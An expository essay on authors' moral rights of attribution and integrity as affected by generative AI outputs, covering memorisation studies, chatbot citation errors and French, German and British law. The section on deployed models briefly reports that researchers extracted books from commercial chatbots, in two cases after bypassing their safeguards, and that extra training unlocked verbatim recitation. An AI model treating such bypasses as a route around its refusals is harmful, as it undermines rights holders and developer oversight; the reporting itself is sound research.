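# Moral rights of authors and the outputs of generative AI models

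## What moral rights are and where generative models touch them

Moral rights are an author's personal rights in a work, chiefly the right to be named as its author and the right to object when someone distorts it. They are separate from the economic rights to copy the work, adapt it and communicate it to the public, which authors can license or, in many countries, sell. For example, a songwriter might license a song to a record company, allowing it to release recordings and collect the income. If the company then releases a version with half a verse missing and a crude new refrain, the songwriter can still object in countries that protect moral rights.

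*Deconstructing Moral Rights* (Rigamonti, 2006) points out that "moral" in this context means the opposite of "economic" and has nothing to do with good or bad conduct. The term translates the French *droit moral*, which the jurist André Morillot first used in a technical sense in 1872. Scholars usually count four moral rights. The right of attribution protects the author's name, and the right of integrity protects the work's form. The right of disclosure lets the author decide when and how a work first appears, and the right of withdrawal lets the author take it back after a change of conviction if the author compensates the publisher in advance. Courts hardly ever see withdrawal cases, and disclosure matters mostly for unpublished manuscripts. Generative models raise problems for attribution and integrity because a chatbot can reproduce a lyric with lines changed, under the wrong name or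 with no name at all.

The concern here is the human authors whose works went into the model. Whether the chatbot's text has an author of its own is a separate question. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) argues that raw model output should belong to nobody, while others would give rights to the user or even to the machine. Under any of these views, the human authors keep whatever moral rights they had before.

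### The international minimum

Member states of the Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty, added a moral rights provision, Article 6bis, at a conference in Rome in 1928. Its current text lets authors insist that a work is theirs. They can also object if someone distorts, mutilates or otherwise modifies the work, or takes "other derogatory action" against it, in a way that would harm their honour or reputation.

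WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention*, which predates US membership, says the right to claim authorship lets an author use a real name, a pseudonym or no name at all, and change that choice later. The right holds even against people whom the treaty allows to quote without permission, since Article 10(3) requires them to mention the source and the author's name if it appears there. The guide also extends the right to false attribution, so that nobody may put an author's name on a work the author never made. Many scholars disagree because, as Rigamonti explains, moral rights are rights in a work, and the victim of a false attribution need not have written anything. French courts occasionally apply the right of attribution in such cases, while German courts refuse and tend to help the victim on other grounds. If a chatbot puts a poet's name under an invented poem, this disagreement determines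 which branch of law the poet would rely on.

Distortion, mutilation and modification all involve a change to the work. A publisher may not cut chapters from a novel, to take one of WIPO's examples, and a producer may not cut scenes from a play. Someone adapting a novel for the stage has more freedom to change it, but the author can still insist on keeping the plot and the main features of the characters. The 1948 Brussels revision added the words "other derogatory action" because an author's reputation can suffer without any change to the text. Printing a poem word for word in an advertisement for a cause the poet detests would plausibly be such an action.

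The treaty also requires prejudice to the author's honour or reputation, a formula that WIPO calls "very elastic". An obscene line attributed to the songwriter would presumably meet this condition and a misplaced comma in a lyric would presumably not, but many model errors fall somewhere between. French and German law go further than the treaty, since neither generally requires the author to show damage to honour or reputation.

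Article 6bis grants these rights independently of the economic rights and "even after the transfer" of them, which WIPO says "protects the author against himself". The treaty does not forbid an author to waive the rights by contract, but some national statutes do, and elsewhere the courts have some freedom. Moral rights must last at least as long as the economic rights, for which the treaty's general minimum is the author's life plus fifty years. Before the Stockholm revision of 1967, states had to protect moral rights only during the author's lifetime. A country may still let some of these rights lapse after the author's death if its law did not protect all of them after death when it joined. The drafters had common law countries in mind, where authors relied largely on defamation law and a defamation claim normally ends when the person defamed dies.

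Remedies depend entirely on the law of the country where the author claims protection. Countries face little outside pressure over that law. Rigamonti notes that the 1994 WTO agreement on intellectual property excludes Article 6bis from the organisation's dispute procedure, and that the European Union has repeatedly left moral rights to its member states, although it has harmonised nearly everything else in copyright. The same chatbot answer can therefore be subject to three different sets of moral rights when read in Paris, Munich and New York.

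### One right or two

France and Germany, the two classic moral rights countries, relate the personal and economic sides of authors' rights differently. French law is dualist, meaning that the author holds two separable sets of rights. Article L111-1 of the Intellectual Property Code, as reproduced by the legal site French Business Law, distinguishes "intellectual and moral" attributes from economic ones. German law is monist, meaning that there is a single copyright whose personal and economic strands are inseparable. Under section 11 of the *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), in the translation provided by the German Federal Ministry of Justice, copyright protects authors in their "intellectual and personal relationships to the work" and, in the same sentence, in respect of its use.

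The difference is clearest in how long the rights last. French economic rights end seventy years after the author's death, according to the law firm Casalonga's *Copyright in France*, but the moral right never ends. Article L121-1, also on French Business Law, makes it "perpetual, inalienable and imprescriptible", the last meaning that it does not lapse with time. German law treats moral and economic rights as a single right with a single term, so both expire seventy years after death. If a model garbles a poem by someone who died in 1900, an heir could in principle still complain under French law, but not under German copyright law.

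A French author can assign the economic rights outright and keep the moral right, but a German author cannot transfer copyright at all while alive, because the personal element would have to go with it, and so grants rights of use instead. The French moral right cannot be renounced. German law also treats moral rights as inalienable but expressly permits certain contracts about them, within limits set by another section of the Act. Rigamonti calls inalienability by far the most controversial feature of the doctrine, since it restricts what authors and users of works may agree between themselves. A licence from a publisher or record label can therefore allow a provider (the company that develops a model and offers it to the public) to copy a catalogue without settling whether the individual writers can object to a distorted output.

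The publisher or label cannot claim moral rights of its own either, because only the human beings who created a work hold them. Rigamonti cites a Frankfurt appeal court decision that rejected a film production company's request to be named in press materials. A French decision reported as *No Moral Rights for Companies* (2017) likewise held that neither an employment contract nor ownership of the physical copy gives a company the author's moral right.

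Monism makes it awkward for heirs to exercise the right after the author's death, because the right is based on a relationship with the work that they never had. Pierer, in *Authors' Moral Rights after Death*, argues that heirs hold it as trustees and that the author's wishes are "frozen" at death. The German Federal Court of Justice came close to this view in a dispute over the Passion Play at Oberammergau, a Bavarian village. The play's director had designed a new stage set in 1930. Long after his death the organisers altered it, and his daughter sued. The court considered her father's interests and disregarded hers. She lost, partly because nothing connected the altered set with her father's name, so people were unlikely to blame him for it. The same reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots, because an altered text does its author more harm when the author's name is attached. In a later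 case, over a remodelled church, the court accepted that an author's interests may weigh less years or decades after death.

Both theories rest on the idea that a work expresses its author's personality. Moldawer (2026), in *The Emperor's New Clothes of Originality in the Post-Authorial Era*, traces this idea to three German philosophers. Kant saw a book as the author's speech to the public, so a pirate printer was speaking in the author's name without authority. Fichte argued that readers can make a book's thoughts their own, but that each writer gives those thoughts a form nobody else could, and this form remains the writer's property. Hegel saw property as the embodiment of a person's will and a creative work as an extension of that will. Moldawer does not find this reasoning sound and contrasts it with Hume's view of authorship as a matter of custom and experience. Applying a statute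 does not require settling that disagreement. Still, the theory explains why moral rights belong to people and not companies, and Fichte's distinction between thought and form is relevant whenever a model borrows a manner of writing without borrowing any sentences.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights amount to a statistical picture of the training text. To answer a prompt, the system calculates probabilities for the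 next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it step by step until it fits the prompt, which also involves chance.

Elmahjub stresses that models do not store copies of their training data in a simple, retrievable sense. That is a fair description of the weights, but models can still reproduce training text through memorisation. When a passage occurs many times in the training data, as a famous lyric does across hundreds of websites, training can push the probability of each correct next token close to 1. A prompt with the song's title may then lead the model to generate text that follows the original.

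A model that has memorised a lyric can still easily make mistakes when reproducing it. If the lyric is 200 tokens long, the model gives each correct token a 99 per cent chance, and the system picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, the chance of a flawless copy is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per token, it is about 82 per cent. Real systems often favour the most probable token, which improves the odds, and a model may return to the original wording after an error. But memorisation still commonly produces near-copies with a word swapped or a line missing, which is why the same answer so often both reproduces and distorts a work.

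The same procedure produces hallucinations when the model has memorised little or nothing of what the user asks for. The model still assigns probabilities, the system still draws tokens, and the result reads just as fluently. The second verse of an obscure song and the songwriter's name beneath it may both be invented, since names are also generated as tokens and the basic procedure doesn't check either the verse or the name against a record of the song.

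Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides such a record. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the model's input as the basis for its answer. A fetched page often includes a title and an author's name, so the system can credit the author, which a model working from its weights alone cannot do reliably. The model still writes the answer token by token, so it can misquote the page, leave out the name or attach the citation to the wrong sentence.

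### Four events in the output

A generative model's output can bear on an author's moral rights in four ways. It may reproduce a work closely enough that someone who knows the work would recognise it. It may distort the work by changing lines, dropping a verse or mixing invented text with the real text. It may misattribute a work by giving a real work the wrong author's name, leaving the name off, or putting a real author's name on an invented work. Or it may imitate an author's style without copying any particular work.

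Questions about economic and moral rights often arise together. If a user asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics, the answer may give the first verse correctly, change two lines of the chorus, invent a bridge and credit the singer who made the song famous instead of the songwriter. The correct verse mainly concerns economic rights, although the songwriter can object to the wrong credit. The altered chorus and invented bridge concern the right of integrity, and the objection is stronger if they appear under the songwriter's name.

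Creative workers do not always keep these events apart. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people working in visual art and design, writing and programming. Its review of the lawsuits against AI companies groups the failure to name creators and the commercial use of their names, styles or likenesses under "credit". It also cites research in which creative workers were willing to accept less money in return for attribution, so missing attribution should not be treated as minor compared with lost pay.

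Article 6bis protects an author in relation to a work, and a style is not a work, so imitation of style is legally different from the other cases. Elmahjub imagines an art historian asking an image generator for "a lost sketch by Käthe Kollwitz", the German artist, of a mother sheltering her child from a data storm. The result has Kollwitz's anguished charcoal line but copies none of her drawings. Passing it off as hers would be false attribution, with the uncertainties already described. Otherwise, it is hard to identify a work that has been distorted. Kollwitz died in 1945, so her moral rights under German copyright law expired at the end of 2015 in any case. A living illustrator whose name users type into the same prompt has moral rights in every drawing she has published, but to rely on the right of integrity she would have to show which of those drawings the new picture alters.

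## How often models reproduce, alter and miscredit works

Researchers have measured some of these events much better than others. They have carefully studied how much of a book a model can reproduce, and have done some work on how often chatbots credit news to the wrong source. Evidence of alteration is mostly a by-product of counting near-copies, which also reveals the changes in them.

### Why a text loses its author's name

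A printed novel has its author's name on the cover, title page and copyright notice, and a news page usually has a byline. Before training a model on such text, developers use software to remove menus, headers and other material around the main text, which can easily remove the byline too. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Owns the Output?* that the removal of rights information "often occurs during the training stage", but they do not measure how often.

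The software then cuts the text into sequences, often several thousand tokens long. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 77,000 words, or just over 100,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens per sequence, the book fills about thirteen sequences, and only the first contains the title page. The other twelve rarely mention J. K. Rowling, though they mention Harry often.

Many copies of a passage never had the right author's name nearby, because fans post favourite lines without credit and books quote other books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They recovered text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations that Coates had used, including a passage from the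 King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A system that found those words in Coates's book and credited them to him would be wrong.

A model generates names the same way it generates other words, so the most familiar name can replace the right one. If websites mention a song's singer far more often than its songwriter, the singer's name may well be more likely to follow "written by". Lemley and Cooper (2026) add in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even the people who build a model typically cannot tell where in the weights a particular text is stored, so they cannot simply label it.

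Outsiders cannot easily link an output back to its source either. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that commercial services do not disclose their training data. Tracing tools, which a later section covers, therefore have little to search.

### How a passage comes out half right

Suppose a model has memorised one line of a song well and the next badly, and each line is twenty tokens long. In the first line, each correct token has a probability of 0.99, given that the tokens before it were correct, so the chance of getting the whole line right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. In the second line, the probability is 0.6 per token, so the chance of a perfect line is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. On average, the model produces only 1.5 correct tokens of the second line before its first mistake.

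After that mistake, the model may continue with invented lines that fit the song's subject and rhyme scheme. The output doesn't show the user which lines the songwriter wrote.

A model can reproduce a real passage exactly on one attempt and with changes on another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave an early Meta Llama model some text from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability of various continuations. Fitzgerald's exact words had a probability of 0.143, a slightly altered version 0.148, and another near-copy 0.067. The model would therefore produce one of these three versions in about 36 per cent of attempts, and about 60 per cent of those would contain a change. For some other passages, the exact text had essentially no chance of appearing, while near-copies had a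 combined probability above 0.85. A test that counts only exact copies would miss these passages, even though altered text is what an author relying on the right of integrity would complain about.

Many of the changes are trivial, though. When Lemley and Cooper compared a generated copy of the first *Harry Potter* book with the British edition, most of the differences were formatting or American spellings.

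### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers can read the model's output probabilities directly instead of prompting it thousands of times. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

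The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model fifty tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next fifty exactly. They counted a probability of at least 0.1 per cent as a successful extraction, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. From books published after the models were trained, they extracted only standard copyright notices and popular quotations.

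Most models had memorised very little of most books. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the recoverable share was below 0.4 per cent in every model. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model. By this measure, about 96 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book and practically all of George Orwell's *1984* were recoverable from it. The recoverable share of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49 per cent, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for two models of similar size by other developers. The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from just its first few words.

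These shares depend on how much of the original the researchers supply. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the figure for the same model rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when they lengthened the prompt from 50 tokens to 800. "Memorised" therefore covers everything from a book that a model reproduces almost unprompted to one that it reproduces only for someone who already has a good part of the text.

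The length of the match matters because a short one may be a coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages that were not in that data. When a match required only ten tokens, the model reproduced the unseen passages about 24 per cent as often as the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable wording. Researchers usually require fifty tokens, or about 37 words. This standard suits novels better than songs, since a whole chorus can be shorter than that.

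Even a few repetitions of a sentence in the training data can affect a model. *Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models to study memorisation, inserting sentences into the training text a known number of times. The models began to slightly favour the inserted wording over a paraphrase after as few as four copies, a much weaker effect than reciting the sentence. Developers can also reduce memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) trained an open model with selected tokens left out of the training calculation, and the model showed no verbatim recall of test passages that appeared up to 128 times in its training data.

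### Books and short texts in deployed models

Companies add safeguards against recitation to the systems they sell, so results for bare models do not directly apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book's opening when the researchers simply asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. To exclude coincidental matches, the team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book.

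Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude, 76.8 per cent from Gemini, 70.3 per cent from Grok and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. Even that is probably more than they would recover of a typical book, because they mainly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily and mostly reported the best run for each.

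Text that did not count as copied is also relevant to moral rights. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones* in its original words, it produced scenes with George R. R. Martin's characters and elements of his plot, but no passage close enough to count as a copy. In one scene, the knight Ser Waymar whispers "For the Watch" before a fight. The team searched the novel and confirmed that the scene was not copied from it. A reader who had asked for the novel and didn't know it well could easily mistake such a scene for Martin's own.

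In a larger study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested models on 81 copyrighted books. GPT-4o, as OpenAI supplied it, never copied more than 26 words in a row. After extra training on other books, the models they tested reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book by the team's own measure, a figure that is in dispute. Some copied runs were longer than 460 words.

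Cooper (2026) rejects the headline percentage in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The measure counts any run of five matching words and pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained summaries of the excerpts, so a capable model could have rebuilt short phrases from the words it was given. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would have shown how much of the score was coincidence, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

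Cooper also objected that the paper gave no breakdown of match lengths, but a version of it does. When the extra training used a different author's books, about 77 per cent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. But for GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least fifty words covered 69 per cent of the book, which coincidence cannot explain. Cooper, who co-wrote the stricter studies described above, accepts that the long runs are genuine. The extra training therefore revealed substantial memorisation of some books, but 85 to 90 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how much.

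The best-known evidence on lyrics comes from *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich judgment on altered song lyrics, discussed in its own section below. Riddles offer a rough comparison, since they are also short and exist in many copies. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports how often nine models completed known riddles in nearly the original words. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 43 per cent of them, and GPT-5.4 for somewhat under a third. Qwen3.5 did so for only 3 per cent but closely paraphrased many others. If the same holds for lyrics, a user could get the songwriter's words from one chatbot and a paraphrase from another.

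### Wrong and missing credit

Attribution should be easiest for systems that search the web, because the page they fetch often names its source. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested eight such tools in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review. They took ten articles from each of twenty publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

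They then checked whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and URL. An answer with the correct publisher but a wrong URL, for example, counted as partially incorrect. Overall, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, with rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. Licensing deals did not guarantee better results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI.

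The tools also invented references. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers contained invented or broken links. Some of these links accompanied a correctly identified article, so the figures don't measure how often the tools invented books or papers. More importantly for moral rights, the testers did not check whether the answers named the journalist, so a tool could score full marks while omitting the one person who might have a right of attribution.

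For a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary questions about the news. The full report by the EBU and BBC found that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem and 31 per cent had a significant problem with sourcing. One sourcing problem was crediting a broadcaster with an incorrect claim it had not made, which is close to false attribution. The EBU (2025) also found major inaccuracies, including invented details, in 20 per cent of answers.

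Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with a rate of 72 per cent compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. If all four answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. Answers were also improving. In the BBC's part of the study, 37 per cent had significant problems, down from 51 per cent in a BBC test from February 2025, according to a comparison by ASIS, an association for security professionals. The assistants have since moved to newer models, so these 2025 figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

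### Ordinary use and harm to authors

None of these studies shows how often ordinary users encounter a distorted or miscredited work. Few people prompt a chatbot with fifty tokens of a novel, and Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar acknowledge that their queries may not reflect typical use. The number of requests matters as much as the error rate. If a prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a memorised passage, a million such prompts will produce about a thousand copies, but a hundred will probably produce none. Only the providers have the conversation logs that would show how many such prompts users send.

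Many users are not looking for a work. Wührl and colleagues cite research finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT queries ask for information and another quarter for help with writing. Someone who asks for help with writing may publish a sentence the model memorised without knowing that it has an author. None of the citation tests would cover this case, because the user never asked for a source.

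There is even less evidence on harm, because these studies assessed texts and links and did not follow what happened to the authors. Wührl and colleagues argue that creators can build a reputation for expertise only if people credit them for their work. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the readership, commissions or standing of authors whom chatbots credit with those of similar authors whom they don't. The risk probably also varies between authors. The books that models can reproduce at length are mostly famous, and many readers would recognise their authors without a credit. With a little-known songwriter's work, a chatbot is less likely to reproduce a lyric accurately and more likely to invent a verse or name someone else as the writer.

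## The right to be named, applied to model outputs

The French rule on naming authors is shorter than the German and British ones. Article L121-1 of the Intellectual Property Code, as French Business Law translates it, gives the author "the right to respect for his name, his capacity and his work". "Capacity" here means the status of being the author. The article doesn't list particular uses, such as publication or performance, and the author need not register or announce anything. Authors can choose in a will who will exercise the right after their death.

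Section 13 of the German Copyright Act gives the author "the right to be identified as the author of the work", in the translation from the German Federal Ministry of Justice. The German text uses the slightly broader term "recognition" (*Anerkennung*). According to lecture notes from the Universität Greifswald (2026), authors can declare a work theirs at any time and defend that claim against others. Section 13 also lets the author decide whether the work carries a name, and which one. If a novelist publishes under a pseudonym and a chatbot prints her legal name beneath an extract, she can argue that this breaches section 13 even though the name is accurate. GEMA, the claimant in the Munich lyrics case *GEMA v OpenAI*, also pleaded section 13.

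British law gives authors a much narrower right to be named. Section 77 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lists when the right applies. For a poem or novel, these occasions are commercial publication, public performance and communication to the public, which includes putting the text online. The name must be "clear and reasonably prominent".

Under section 78, authors have no claim unless they have asserted the right. They can do so in the contract that transfers the copyright, which binds the buyer and later owners, or in a signed document, which binds only people who have notice of it. British novels usually include a line on the copyright page saying that the author has asserted the right. It is unclear whether a company has notice of that line if its software copied the page and deleted it without anyone reading it, but a letter to the company would remove the doubt.

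Songwriters have a weaker position than poets, because communication to the public does not trigger the section 77 right for words meant to be sung. A songwriter whose lyric appears in a chatbot's answer would have to argue that the answer is a commercial publication. Section 175 helps, since it counts making a work available through an electronic retrieval system as commercial publication. This fits a chatbot that fetches web pages better than one that generates the lyric from its weights. Journalists have no right to be named in work made for reporting current events, so a British reporter could not use section 77 against a chatbot that leaves the byline off such work.

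Section 84 contains a separate right against false attribution. It belongs to any person, author or not, and nobody has to assert it. It lasts until 20 years after the person's death, whereas the right to be named lasts as long as the copyright.

### Four questions about an output

Before applying these rules to a model's output, a court would need to find a protected work in it. German law protects only "the author's own intellectual creations", and a new text that keeps "sufficient distance" from an older work is not an adaptation of it. A stock phrase or a new poem on the same subject would therefore not meet this requirement. The law sets no minimum number of words, and the fifty-token threshold in the memorisation studies has no legal force. A court may well find a protected work in four distinctive lines of verse but may find none in fifty tokens of standard wording.

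The court would then ask whether the right covers this kind of use. In Britain, the list in section 77 largely settles this. French and German law have no such list, but a provider might object that a chatbot's answer goes to one person, not to the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weakened this objection on 27 June 2024 when, according to MTR Legal's *Right to Recognition of Authorship*, it held that someone can violate section 13 by disputing authorship to the author alone. A poet could cite this ruling if a chatbot told her that someone else wrote her poem, provided the court treats the answer as the provider's statement. The ruling would help her less if the chatbot merely left out her name, since an omission does not necessarily dispute her authorship.

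The next question is whether the author's name is missing or wrong. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed in *Microstock-Portal* (2023) that leaving out the name can be enough for a breach.

That case was mainly about the last question, whether consent or custom excuses the omission. A professional photographer sold his pictures through a website that offered cheap licences, and customers had licensed them more than 888,000 times. His contract with the website allowed customers to name him but didn't require it. One customer used a photograph as a web page background without naming him, and he sued.

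The Bundesgerichtshof ruled against him. It held that authors cannot waive the core of the right but can otherwise agree, expressly or tacitly, not to exercise it. To decide whether such an agreement is fair, courts consider the kind of work, the purpose and length of the contract, whether the author can revoke the waiver, and the customs of the trade. A permanent waiver for everything an author ever produces would be much harder to defend than one for particular pictures.

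A provider that licenses a photo library on similar terms could probably rely on the photographers' waivers, as the website's customer did. A provider that copied a poem from the open web has no contract with the poet to rely on. It might point out that AI companies don't usually name the people who wrote their training texts, but in *Microstock-Portal* custom was only one factor in judging an agreement that the photographer had actually made. British authors can give up more, because they can waive any of these rights in a signed document, even for all their future works.

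### Real stanzas with missing or wrong names

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding poem and receives four lines by a living poet, word for word and without her name. If the lines are distinctive enough, the poet has a good claim in France and Germany unless she agreed to the omission. In Britain she must also have asserted her right in a way that binds the provider.

The provider might reply that the name was already missing from the page it copied. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) rejected a similar defence. A street artist had put up a mural in Paris of an Asian Marianne, the female symbol of the French Republic. By the time a film crew from the political party La France Insoumise recorded it a month later, someone had replaced his name with "STYX". The party and its founder used the image in three videos without crediting anyone.

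The court accepted that they had not removed the name, but it still found a breach of the right of attribution, because they planned to distribute the videos widely and should have looked for the author. They had not even contacted STYX. The artist showed that typing the words on the mural's flag into Instagram quickly led to his work.

This precedent is useful to the poet but imperfect, because the party's staff chose the mural, whereas nobody at the provider chose her stanza or knew that the model would produce it. A court might therefore decide that the provider had no occasion to search for her name. That argument is much weaker for a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, because the page it retrieves often names the poet.

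If the chatbot credits the stanza to another poet, two people may have a claim. The real author can complain that her name is missing and, under the opening sentence of section 13, that the answer denies her authorship. The other poet can complain that he is credited with lines he didn't write. He has no right of attribution in the stanza, so in Britain he would rely on section 84. For text communicated to the public, that section applies only if the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false. A provider may know that its model sometimes invents credits but have no reason to doubt this one until the poet complains.

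In Germany, he would rely on the general personality right, which protects a person's identity and reputation outside copyright. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, derives this right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. The court says the right fills gaps left by more specific freedoms, especially when modern developments create new risks. The right is flexible enough to cover a chatbot's mistake, but its limits are less predictable than section 84's.

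When a chatbot alters a stanza but names its real author, the credit is correct, so the poet's main objection is to the changes, which fall under the right of integrity. But the answer also attributes words to her that she never wrote. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Böll-decision* (1980), brought by the novelist Heinrich Böll, the court held that freedom of opinion does not protect inaccurate quotation. Critics also may not present their own reading of an ambiguous statement as a quotation, even if the reading is reasonable. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2012) repeated that anyone quoting such a statement must mark their interpretation as their own. A chatbot that puts a paraphrase in quotation marks does what these rulings forbid. But the rulings concerned opinions attributed to real people, and a poet would probably need to show that the changed line misrepresents her in a way that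 matters.

In British law, section 84 prohibits a dealer from knowingly selling an altered artwork as the artist's unaltered work. It has no matching rule for poems, so the poet would have to argue that the altered stanza is a new text falsely attributed to her. That argument is easier to make if the model has rewritten three of its four lines than if it has changed one adjective.

### Books that don't exist

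On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for a syndicated supplement and had not checked the result. The invented titles included *Tidewater Dreams*, credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir, both living novelists. The list described the plots as if the books had been published.

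No work by Allende or Weir appears in these entries, and a name is not itself a work, however famous, so a claim based on the right of attribution fails at the outset. In a French case, a screenwriter surnamed Sango sued Coca-Cola for selling a drink called "Coca-Cola light sango", because he also used his surname professionally. The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest civil court, held that an author's right to respect for his name is attached to a work that bears the imprint of his personality.

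The court considered the screenwriter's personality rights separately and rejected that claim too. He hadn't shown that the French public or the film industry particularly associated the name with him, and the phone book listed many other people with the same name. Allende would have a stronger claim, because the reading list told readers that she had written a particular novel, whereas nobody buying the drink would think the screenwriter had made it. The list would also strengthen a little-known novelist's claim, since it would identify her by profession as well as by name. French courts have occasionally applied the right of attribution to false credits, but the reasoning in the soft drink case makes that hard to justify when the author's own work is absent.

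In German law, the claim would again rest on the general personality right. Allende would have difficulty showing harm, because it is rather flattering for a reading list to recommend an invented novel under her name. She could argue that the entry misinforms her readers about what she writes, or that people who can't find the book will blame her. Her case would be much stronger if the invented novel promoted a cause she opposes.

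Even section 84 of the British Act may not cover the reading list. It protects people from having a literary work falsely attributed to them, and *Tidewater Dreams* was only a title and a short description. Section 84 would fit much better if a chatbot went on to write the opening chapter under Allende's name, because there would then be a text, and section 84, unlike the right to be named, does not exclude computer-generated works.

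### Writing in an author's style

A user may also ask for a new story "in the style of" a living novelist. If the model copies none of her sentences, characters or plots, the story contains none of her work, so she has no right to be named as its author and would probably object if she were. The label "in the style of" is accurate because it tells readers that the story is an imitation.

Labels do not always prevent false attribution. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the English High Court considered spoof diaries of the politician Alan Clark in the London *Evening Standard*. Each column named the journalist who had written it, but the heading and Clark's photograph suggested that Clark was the author, and Clark won. A chatbot that prints a novelist's name in large type and "in the style of" in small type would run a similar risk. If the user deletes the label and posts the story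 as the novelist's, the user is the more obvious defendant.

Copyright does not protect style because it covers the particular form an author gives a work and leaves ideas and methods free for others to use. Short sentences, unreliable narrators and rainy settings are all methods. Other writers need them, and most authors learned theirs from someone else.

The case for changing this rule is that imitation no longer takes much time or skill. A model can produce a hundred imitations in an afternoon, and some of them may compete with the author's own work. Kyi and colleagues point out that creative professionals develop a style over many years, and that damage to reputation is among the harms these workers report. Some visual artists already use Glaze, a program that slightly changes images before they go online so that models trained on them learn the wrong style. An artist who has to disguise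 her pictures this way might reasonably want legal help.

But a right in style would also bind human writers. Courts would have to distinguish an author's style from a genre, and established authors could use the right against beginners. In France, where moral rights never expire, Hemingway's heirs might be able to object indefinitely to other writers' terse dialogue. These are strong reasons to leave style free. A narrower rule could target the commercial use of a living author's name to sell or label imitations. This would protect readers and the author's reputation. It wouldn't restore commissions lost to unlabelled imitations, but that loss is economic, and a right to be named is poorly suited to repairing it.

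### Training without credit

Many authors want credit for the use of their work in training, even if no output shows it. Kyi and colleagues define credit as acknowledging the worker's contribution to the model, which would mean naming people whose texts never appear in an output.

The legal argument in favour starts from the copying of the work during training. Article L121-1 does not limit respect for the author's name to cases where the public can see the work. Mezzi and colleagues note that the right of attribution in Bulgaria applies to any use of a work, and that in many countries it extends to adaptations. If a model or its output counts as an adaptation, the people who wrote the training texts might have a right to credit. In *Microstock-Portal*, the German court said the right includes recognition of the author's position as creator and documentation of that position in the outside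 world. A public list of training sources would provide some of that documentation.

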